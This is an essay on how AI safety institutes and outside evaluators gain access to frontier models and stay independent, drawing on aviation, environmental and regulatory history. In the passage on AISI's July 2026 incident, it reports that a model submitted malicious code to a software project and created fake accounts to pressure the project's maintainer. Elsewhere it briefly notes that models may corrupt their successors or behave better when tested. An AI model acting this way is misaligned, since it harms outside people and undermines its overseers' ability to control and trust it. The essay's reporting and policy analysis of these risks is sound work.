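An institute would also be warning about harm that had not happened yet. The NTSB can cite a crash as evidence, and after one that killed 67 people, the FAA acted on its urgent request in three days. The tower controllers had made much the same request before the crash, without success. An institute that tests models before release will usually be in the controllers' position. Its findings will be probabilities, and a regulator that disagrees with them may look reasonable until something goes wrong.

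The ban on using reports in damages suits would also work differently for AI. The ban would make sense for an investigation after an AI accident, when engineers need to explain freely what went wrong. But a report written before release can show that the company knew of a danger and went ahead. If the law kept that report out of court, the company would have less reason to heed the warning.

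## Do companies tell less to an agency that can punish them?

An institute can only warn about dangers it can see. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and NIOSH can enter a workplace, but AISI sees only what companies agree to show it. People disagree about whether stronger powers would help it see more. Some think companies are open with AISI because it cannot punish them, and that they would give only the legal minimum to a tester that could fine them or delay a release. Others think companies are open only while it suits them, so an institute with no legal right to see models will lose access to them when it most needs it.

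Both groups could be right, because a law can get an institute access to a model much more easily than it can get an engineer to mention that the last training run looked strange.

### When does it pay to report a bad result?

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and gets a worrying result. It can tell an agency that has the power to delay the release, or it can keep quiet. In this invented example, reporting brings technical help worth 1, but also a 40% chance of a delay that costs 10. The expected value of reporting is

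1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.

A company that hides the result loses nothing unless somebody finds out, and then it loses 20 through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If q is the chance of discovery, the expected value of hiding is −20q.

| Chance of discovery | Reporting | Hiding | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | −2 | Hide |
| 15% | −3 | −3 | No difference |
| 20% | −3 | −4 | Report |

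The simplest argument for voluntary access is that if the agency had no power to delay the model, reporting would be worth +1, and the company would report even if nobody could catch it hiding something.

An agency that can delay a model can still make honesty the better choice for a company. The next table starts from a 10% chance of discovery, at which the company does better by hiding information, and makes one change at a time.

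| Change | Reporting | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −2 |
| A safe harbour cuts the chance of a delay to 20% for companies that report promptly | −1 | −2 |
| Inspections raise the chance of discovery to 20% | −3 | −4 |
| Whistleblowers have their own 10% chance of exposing a hidden result | −3 | −3.8 |
| Faster decisions halve the cost of a delay | −1 | −2 |

With whistleblowers, a result stays hidden only if both the inspectors and the employees fail to expose it. Each has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance of discovery is 19%. Any one of these changes is enough to make the company report.

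A safe harbour, a rule that treats people more gently if they report their own problems, would be difficult to design for AI. Regulators usually offer to reduce a fine, but the company in this example fears the delay, so waiving fines would not help. If the agency instead promised never to delay a model whose developer had been honest about it, the agency could learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release. Faster decisions avoid this problem, though they require enough skilled testers.

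The company's third option is not to run the test, which leaves no result for inspectors to find. Managers who expect a bad result to leave them 2 or 3 worse off whatever they do with it may prefer not to know. So a law that punishes concealment should also require certain tests or let the institute run its own, because otherwise it could reduce safety testing.

The example treats a company as one calculating person who makes this choice once. But many people at AI companies worry about the risks, and a company that works with an institute on every new model has a reason to keep the institute's trust. Companies may therefore be more candid than in the example.

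### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it, but many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, and the FAA pays for most of it.

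A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened and gives a name and phone number. NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person before adding the report to a public database. If they see an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

People who report get two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports as evidence for punishing anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension when:

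- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and about 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The FAA's own programme had also promised immunity, so the increase suggests that people cared about who received the reports as well as about the rules. This evidence is fairly weak, because the FAA's programme lasted less than a year, and air traffic and awareness of NASA's system both grew over the following decades.

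NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. Reports are voluntary, and most are unverified. Immunity gives pilots more reason to report a mistake that a controller could see on radar, such as straying from an assigned altitude, than one that nobody else could notice. The reports are most useful for learning how things go wrong, and they give only a minimum count of how often that happens.

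NASA runs a safe harbour alongside an active enforcer, the FAA, which can still punish pilots on other evidence. If the FAA couldn't punish them, its promise of leniency would give them no reason to report. The system therefore doesn't show that people are candid where nobody can punish them.

An AI institute would have trouble offering companies the kind of confidential reporting that aviation uses. Hundreds of thousands of people work in aviation, so a report without names is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a description of a new model's behaviour would often reveal which company built it. A confidential channel for those companies' employees would be more practical because thousands of people work there, although a manager might still recognize an incident that only a small team knew about.

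A company can also use a disclosure to buy time, a risk that reports from pilots mostly do not carry. In 1990 the FAA began letting airlines avoid fines if they disclosed their own violations and stopped them at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 of its jets. An FAA supervisor accepted the report, and Southwest kept flying passengers on some of the planes for about another week. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million only after two of its inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest paid $7.5 million in 2009.

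### Does the threat of inspection make companies more honest?

American environmental law provides some of the best evidence on companies. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has offered to waive most or all of the punitive part of a fine when a company finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the law.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied who used this offer in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Plants were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the example above, since enforcement makes a company think discovery is more likely, and immunity makes reporting less risky. But regulators choose their targets, so plants that recently faced enforcement may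 simply have had more violations to disclose.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that promised to police themselves then complied better with the law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it.

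These results support part of each side's argument. Companies seem to keep voluntary commitments more reliably under regular surveillance, but they do not keep promises made under a direct threat. The finding about poor records is a problem for voluntary access, because the companies an institute most needs to watch may be the least likely to keep their promises.

In a follow-up study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators paid less attention to companies that had disclosed violations, and that those companies went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. So a regulator can sometimes reward honesty with fewer inspections without compliance getting worse.

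A study of workplace safety has a stronger design. California's regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, so the inspected ones did not differ systematically from the rest. David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury claims fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Employers could have achieved part of this by discouraging claims, but minor injuries are much easier to hide than serious ones, and hiding minor injuries is unlikely to reduce costs by so much.

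Factory inspectors can recognize a missing guard rail, but AI testers often do not know which of a company's thousands of experiments should worry them, so they depend more on somebody telling them where to look. A right to inspect might therefore raise the chance of finding a problem much less than it does in a factory.

### What AISI got by asking

AISI's access to models grew without a law requiring it. Some companies refused to give it models in 2024. In 2025, the government signed non-binding memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that included cooperation with the institute.

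The companies sometimes gave AISI more than a finished model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let AISI study unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, and models with some protections removed. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them. The American institute, then called CAISI, found a way to take over a user's session with one of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. A legal demand for "the model" might not have covered the unreleased safeguards, and a company's lawyers could have disputed this for weeks.

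Cooperation also helped after AISI's own accident in July 2026, when models acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI published an incident report and then investigated why the model had gone beyond its limits, while Anthropic did its own analysis of the model's behaviour. If AISI had been able to fine Anthropic for that behaviour, each would have had reason to blame the other, and their lawyers would probably have read everything before publication.

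In September 2026 AISI lost some of this access, for reasons that had nothing to do with punishment:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 September | The press reports that Anthropic has withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI |
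| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |

Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI had been unable to test before release. The launches on 22 September brought Anthropic's second refusal within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

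The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That worry is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, though a leak from AISI was unlikely. A senior official gave Politico a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

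Anthropic seems to have complied. It had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organizations, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither company would comment on the request.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again share models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had already lost access to Anthropic's newest model by 9 September, so the interruption probably lasted at least a month for Anthropic.

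This episode counts against the theory that an agency keeps its access if it can't punish companies. AISI had no power to punish anyone and had worked with both companies for years, but it still lost access to their new models when a government with more influence over them asked. The reversal doesn't make access secure, since the same officials could repeat the request.

### Could a British law have kept the models coming?

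Suppose Parliament had already required developers to give AISI every new model four weeks before selling it in Britain. The White House had only made a request, so a company could have replied that British law required it to share the model. The administration would have had to decide whether to press American companies to break an ally's law. It might well have let the matter drop, in which case AISI would have received Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's new models.

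The companies could also have satisfied both governments by releasing the models later in Britain. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. A British law would therefore have ensured that AISI saw a model before British customers did, but not before American customers did. A month's delay would make AISI's early warning much less valuable, because a dangerous model released in America can help someone attack a British hospital.

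The law would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because its duty would have applied to sales in Britain and Anthropic was offering the model only to American organizations. The EU AI Office's power to demand access has a similar gap, since it mainly covers models already on the European market.

A British law would also be much weaker if the US government ordered a company not to share a model with AISI than if it only asked. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it had issued such an order about AISI, the company would have had to obey, and Britain could only have responded by keeping the model off the British market. Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than over companies whose staff and computers are mostly in America.

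So a law would probably have helped in September 2026, but less than its supporters might hope. It would have given two companies a good reason to refuse their own government, but Britain would still have needed an agreement with the United States to be confident of seeing the most sensitive models early.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

While AISI was waiting for models, private evaluators were gaining more access inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be accountable to the public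 but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee level" access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organizations that would work inside the company. The terms were narrower than Altman had suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with his promise, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

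| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no end date announced | Offices, company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
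| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* describes the terms of METR's work at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms at OpenAI. METR's work there covers bad behaviour by models in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models and mostly reports to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract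 work, though he welcomes it.

Some of the terms protect the evaluators. Transluce takes no payment, can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Other terms would trouble an investigator. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo an embarrassing story about OpenAI, Apollo might be able to say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

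A company can also cut back the access it promised. By 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what this kind of access can produce. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been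 surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. No government institute has published anything comparable about the pace of research inside a company.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR itself thought could be interpreted in several ways.

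Byrne's parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day that withholding the material from the public was no reason to withhold it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a foreign company that refuses.

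A private evaluator may therefore know things about an AI company that the government responsible for public safety does not. Anthropic was willing to show the evidence to people it had chosen, who had accepted its secrecy rules. That fits the theory that companies share more with outsiders who can't punish them. The drawback is that Anthropic controlled who else could learn what those outsiders had learned.

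### Deep access and dependable access

People who argue about access often confuse its depth with its certainty. Depth is how much testers learn about a model, its training and the company's use of it. Certainty is how likely testers are to keep their access when the company, or its government, would rather they did not have it.

Deep access matters because tests of a finished model come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, for instance by corrupting its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognizes a test.

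Guaranteed access matters because a company has the most reason to withdraw access when the findings are worst. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. This goes too far if it means that METR's work is useless, since the public learned something important from the November report. But nobody should expect METR to do the job of a bank supervisor, who has a legal right of access.

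| Who gets access | Depth | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | New models before release, sometimes with safeguards or internal versions | Low, as September 2026 showed |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | Low, because Anthropic can end it |
| The assessors at OpenAI | Selected internal material | Low, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| The EU's AI Office | Mostly models already on the market | High on paper, with little practice yet |

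Bank supervisors can punish banks and still get a great deal of information from them. American examiners work inside the largest banks, can demand almost any record, and can fine a bank or restrict its business. The law also makes candour less risky, because a bank that shows examiners a confidential document from its lawyers keeps the right to withhold it from everyone else. This is strong evidence against the idea that the power to punish always destroys access, though examiners built up these arrangements over many decades and banks cannot easily move away from them.

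Even so, supervisors did not always solve the problems they saw. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Such warnings are confidential, so the public had seen none of them.

Legislators who want to make AISI's access more certain without making it shallower could start by giving it a legal right to see new models, test results and incident reports, and to speak to staff in private. In the disclosure example, this right alone would do little harm to candour. A company that reported a bad result would still get help worth 1 and would face no new risk of a delay, because AISI still could not order one. The company could also keep offering more than the law required, as OpenAI did with its safeguards.

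The risk of delay would return if AISI had to pass everything to a regulator that could stop a release. A law could soften this by barring the regulator from basing fines on information a company volunteers, much as the FAA treats reports to NASA. The regulator would still need the power to stop a model that AISI's own tests showed to be dangerous. Companies would decide how much to tell AISI about their next model based on how the regulator used that power on the first few.

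## Can an institute stay independent of politicians and companies?

An institute that learns of a danger also has to be free to report it when a minister or a company would prefer silence. Independence is hard to judge as a whole, but outsiders can usually answer four narrower questions:

- Who appoints the institute's head, and who can remove him or her?
- Who decides its budget?
- Who has to approve a report before the institute publishes it?
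- Where did its staff work before, and where do they go next?

In 1953, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, faced a dispute over the removal of its director.

### The battery additive

Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he claimed would revive worn-out car batteries. It was mostly two common salts, sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate. The bureau had tested similar powders since the 1920s and found them useless.

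The bureau could not punish Ritchie, but other agencies that relied on its tests could. The Post Office could stop a company's mail if it sold goods by fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against false advertising. Both asked the bureau about AD-X2. Its scientists treated some batteries with the powder, left others untreated and found no meaningful difference.

Ritchie had many satisfied customers, and he took his complaint to the Senate's small business committee. The committee got the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run tests in 1952. In those tests, the powder had some effects on a battery under certain conditions, and Ritchie's supporters treated this as proof that it worked. In February 1953 the Post Office ordered his mail stopped, but the new Eisenhower administration suspended the order within days.

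In March the Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Astin was a physicist who had worked there since 1932. Weeks, who said he was not a scientist, told senators that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the marketplace". He had a point, since users sometimes notice what a laboratory misses. But Ritchie's instructions also told customers to recharge the battery slowly, which can revive a battery without any powder. Unlike the bureau, customers had no untreated battery for comparison, so they could not tell whether the powder had helped.

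Scientific societies and newspapers protested, and about 400 of the bureau's staff were reportedly ready to resign. In April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August Weeks kept him on permanently. That autumn the academy's committee reported that the bureau's battery work was excellent and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969.

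The bureau kept its director and its reputation, but the Commerce Department took over the nontechnical decisions about testing commercial products. The agencies that had the power to act on the bureau's findings backed down. The Post Office dropped its order for good and the FTC later dismissed its own case, so Ritchie could go on selling the powder.

### What protected the bureau?

A president could remove the bureau's director at any time, so Astin had no legal protection. His best protection was the bureau's standing with people Weeks could not ignore, much as Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict. Physicists, manufacturers and the armed forces all used the bureau's measurements. The military also paid for much of its work, so a mass resignation would have interrupted weapons research during the Korean War.

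It also helped that other scientists could check the point in dispute. The academy's committee could examine the battery tests and judge whether they were sound. If Weeks had dismissed Astin for poor management, or given no reason, an outside committee could not have cleared him so easily.

This protection depended on staff being willing to give up their jobs and on newspapers covering a battery powder for several weeks. An agency cannot count on either every time a minister dislikes a result.

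### The American institute in 2026

CAISSI, which was still called CAISI for most of these events, has had less success staying independent. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people believed the administration removed Burns because it was hostile to his former employer. If they are right, Burns lost the job because of where he had worked, before he could publish any unwelcome findings.

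His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the center, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader in November.

| | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | CAISSI, 2026 |
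|---|---|---|
| Director's time at the agency before removal | About 20 years | Four days |
| Apparent reason for removal | A test result | His former employer |
| Could outside scientists settle the dispute? | Yes, by checking the tests | No, because no test was in dispute |
| What happened next | Director back for good within five months | No permanent director seven months later |

At about the same time, the Trump administration told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hsiao (2026) relayed in June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. There are good reasons to keep some of these results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals do the same.

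That kind of secrecy would not explain everything the center stopped publishing. Khanna also asked why it no longer released information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A finding that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's views does not help attackers, and American companies deciding whether to use the model might want to know about it.

Republicans have also supported the center's research. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd (2026) told senior officials in June that more of this research would help American developers of models and tests. He copied the letter to the White House chief of staff and the head of the National Security Agency, among others.

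Congress has had little success getting answers. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department and did not mention CAISSI. She set a new deadline of 6 November, but members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own.

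The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project has had little more success suing for documents about the White House's voluntary testing framework, in which CAISI has a role. It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

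### Is it bad to be close to the White House?

That office may soon have more say over the center. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, so White House involvement began around the time Burns lost his job. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

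Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the administration could politicize decisions about dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They have some reason to worry, because Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI in September. A tester who works for that office might find it hard to argue that a British colleague should see a model.

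Other people think the move could help. The center is small and its parent department has neglected it, so a powerful patron might bring it more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios himself has told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources.

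Both sides may be right, since they are talking about different kinds of strength. A patron can increase the center's budget and still decide what it publishes. The supporters' case would look better if CAISSI got a larger budget and resumed publishing. As of early November, its budget was still $10 million a year and it had not resumed publishing.

### Agencies that could not punish anyone

The history of Congress's own advisers is discouraging for people who hope that an institute will stay out of political trouble if it only gives advice. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain scientific questions to its members. The office could not regulate anyone. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. It produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

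Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that it was slow and that other bodies did similar work, and some conservatives still resented its doubts about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, tried to save it and won a vote in the House, but the final spending law gave it only enough money to close. It shut in September 1995.

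Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so the office still exists on paper, with no staff and no money. Even if the bill to write CAISSI into law passes, Congress could still end the center in practice by leaving its funding out of a spending bill.

NIOSH, the workplace research agency that can inspect but cannot fine, had a similar shock. On 1 April 2025 its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, sent layoff notices to about 900 NIOSH employees, most of the agency's staff. The cuts threatened to end a programme that screens coal miners for lung disease. They also interrupted the certification of respirators, and many American employers may use only respirators that NIOSH has approved.

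The department restored these programmes first. In May a federal judge in West Virginia ordered it to restore the miners' screening, which the law requires. The department also reinstated more than 300 workers that month, including people who certified respirators. It withdrew the remaining layoffs only in January 2026, after nine months in which researchers had good reason to look for other work.

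So NIOSH's most secure work was what a specific law required or what an industry needed to sell its products. General research had fewer defenders who would quickly notice if it stopped. An AI institute might protect itself similarly by providing a service that companies rely on, such as accrediting private testers. But managers could then protect that service while longer-term research shrinks.

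Regulatory powers give only partial protection too. The same reorganization cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, although the department promised to spare drug reviewers and factory inspectors. Cutting a regulator's reviewers delays products that companies want to sell, so those companies will complain. Companies have no such reason to complain about cuts to research on how models deceive their testers, because no product is waiting for the results.

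### Does a statute protect?

A law that creates an institute can also limit the reasons for removing its head. American law has long done this for the members of some commissions. FTC commissioners serve fixed terms, and the statute allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

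In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these faults. A district judge ruled in July that the dismissal was illegal. In September the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. By then, with the main question still undecided, Slaughter had been out of office for most of six months, and the commission had worked in her absence with only Republican members.

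The NTSB's independence law has similar wording, but Trump removed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Members of the National Science Foundation's board had terms fixed by law, but the administration fired all 22 of them in 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. A lawsuit may eventually get some of these people their pay or their posts. If officials at an AI institute were fired, though, a model that worried them would be several generations old by the time a court ruled.

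The Court's reasoning also makes it harder for an American institute to be both powerful and independent. In May 2025, the Court let the dismissal of two other officials take effect in *Trump v. Wilcox*, reasoning that the president may generally remove officers who use executive power on his behalf. An institute that fined companies or stopped releases would be using executive power, while one that only tested models and published the results would have a better argument that it was not. Each further power an institute gained would therefore strengthen the president's claim to control its leaders.

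Congress could avoid this problem by putting the testers in its own branch of government, as it did with GAO. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give executive power to an officer it can remove. GAO can investigate the SEC and publish what it finds, but it cannot fine a stockbroker. So under American law, a body that is well protected from the president cannot also enforce the rules. Congress could still shut it down by cutting its funding, as it did to OTA in 1995.

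A statute is still worth having. A judge was able to restore the coal miners' screening because Congress had ordered the government to provide it. A law requiring an institute to publish a summary of each test by a certain date would give outsiders much firmer grounds to sue than a general instruction to "study AI safety".

### Who pays?

An institute can more easily stay independent of politicians if its money doesn't come from them, and the obvious alternative source is the companies. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a typical application for a new drug, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

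The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency does not lose the fee by rejecting it. The risk comes from how the government sets the terms. The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with industry representatives over what the fees will pay for and how quickly the agency will review applications, then sends the result to Congress. If Congress did not renew the law, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach a deal with the companies it regulates.

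Patients' groups can comment, and since 2007 the law has required public meetings and published minutes. These rules help, but the companies still negotiate the terms and provide the money. Those negotiations led to the review deadlines and to the bunching of approvals just before them.

Fees would be riskier for an AI institute than for the FDA because so few companies would pay them. If five developers split AISI's budget of roughly $80 million equally, each would pay about $16 million, and the institute would lose a fifth of its funding if one refused. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, so no single company has that much influence.

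A government could reduce the problem by separating what companies pay from what the institute receives. The SEC, for example, collects fees on share trades, but Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend. Parliament or Congress could make an AI levy compulsory and set its rate by formula, and the companies would have no part in negotiating the institute's budget. That would protect the institute from the companies but leave it exposed to the legislature. This might be the smaller risk, since legislators have to vote in public.

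### Who hires whom?

AISI needs people who understand the newest models, and most of them have worked for the companies that build those models. A government that refused to hire them would get a more independent but much less competent institute. The worry is that such people may favor companies they owe something to or hope to work for later. But the study of SEC lawyers suggested that ambition can also make public servants tougher.

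It is a more serious problem when senior figures move to AI companies, because they influence policy and have contacts throughout government. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he was the driving force behind the 2023 safety summit and had made many decisions that affected the AI sector.

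Matt Clifford, who had also advised the prime minister on AI, went further by taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah told the AI minister that this was "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing to the company.

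Neither case shows that Anthropic has influenced AISI. ARIA is a different body, and Anthropic withheld models from AISI in September 2026 even though it had hired two people with good connections in London. But a junior tester may hesitate to write a harsh report on an Anthropic model, knowing that the institute's founder now works at the company.

Rules can prevent some conflicts of interest. An institute can bar staff from testing a former employer's models for a year or two, make them sell their shares in AI companies, and require a waiting period before senior officials take lobbying jobs. A long ban on any industry work after leaving would probably do more harm than good, because AISI already pays less than the companies, and few young researchers would accept a job that then kept them out of most of their field.

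### Who supplies the models?

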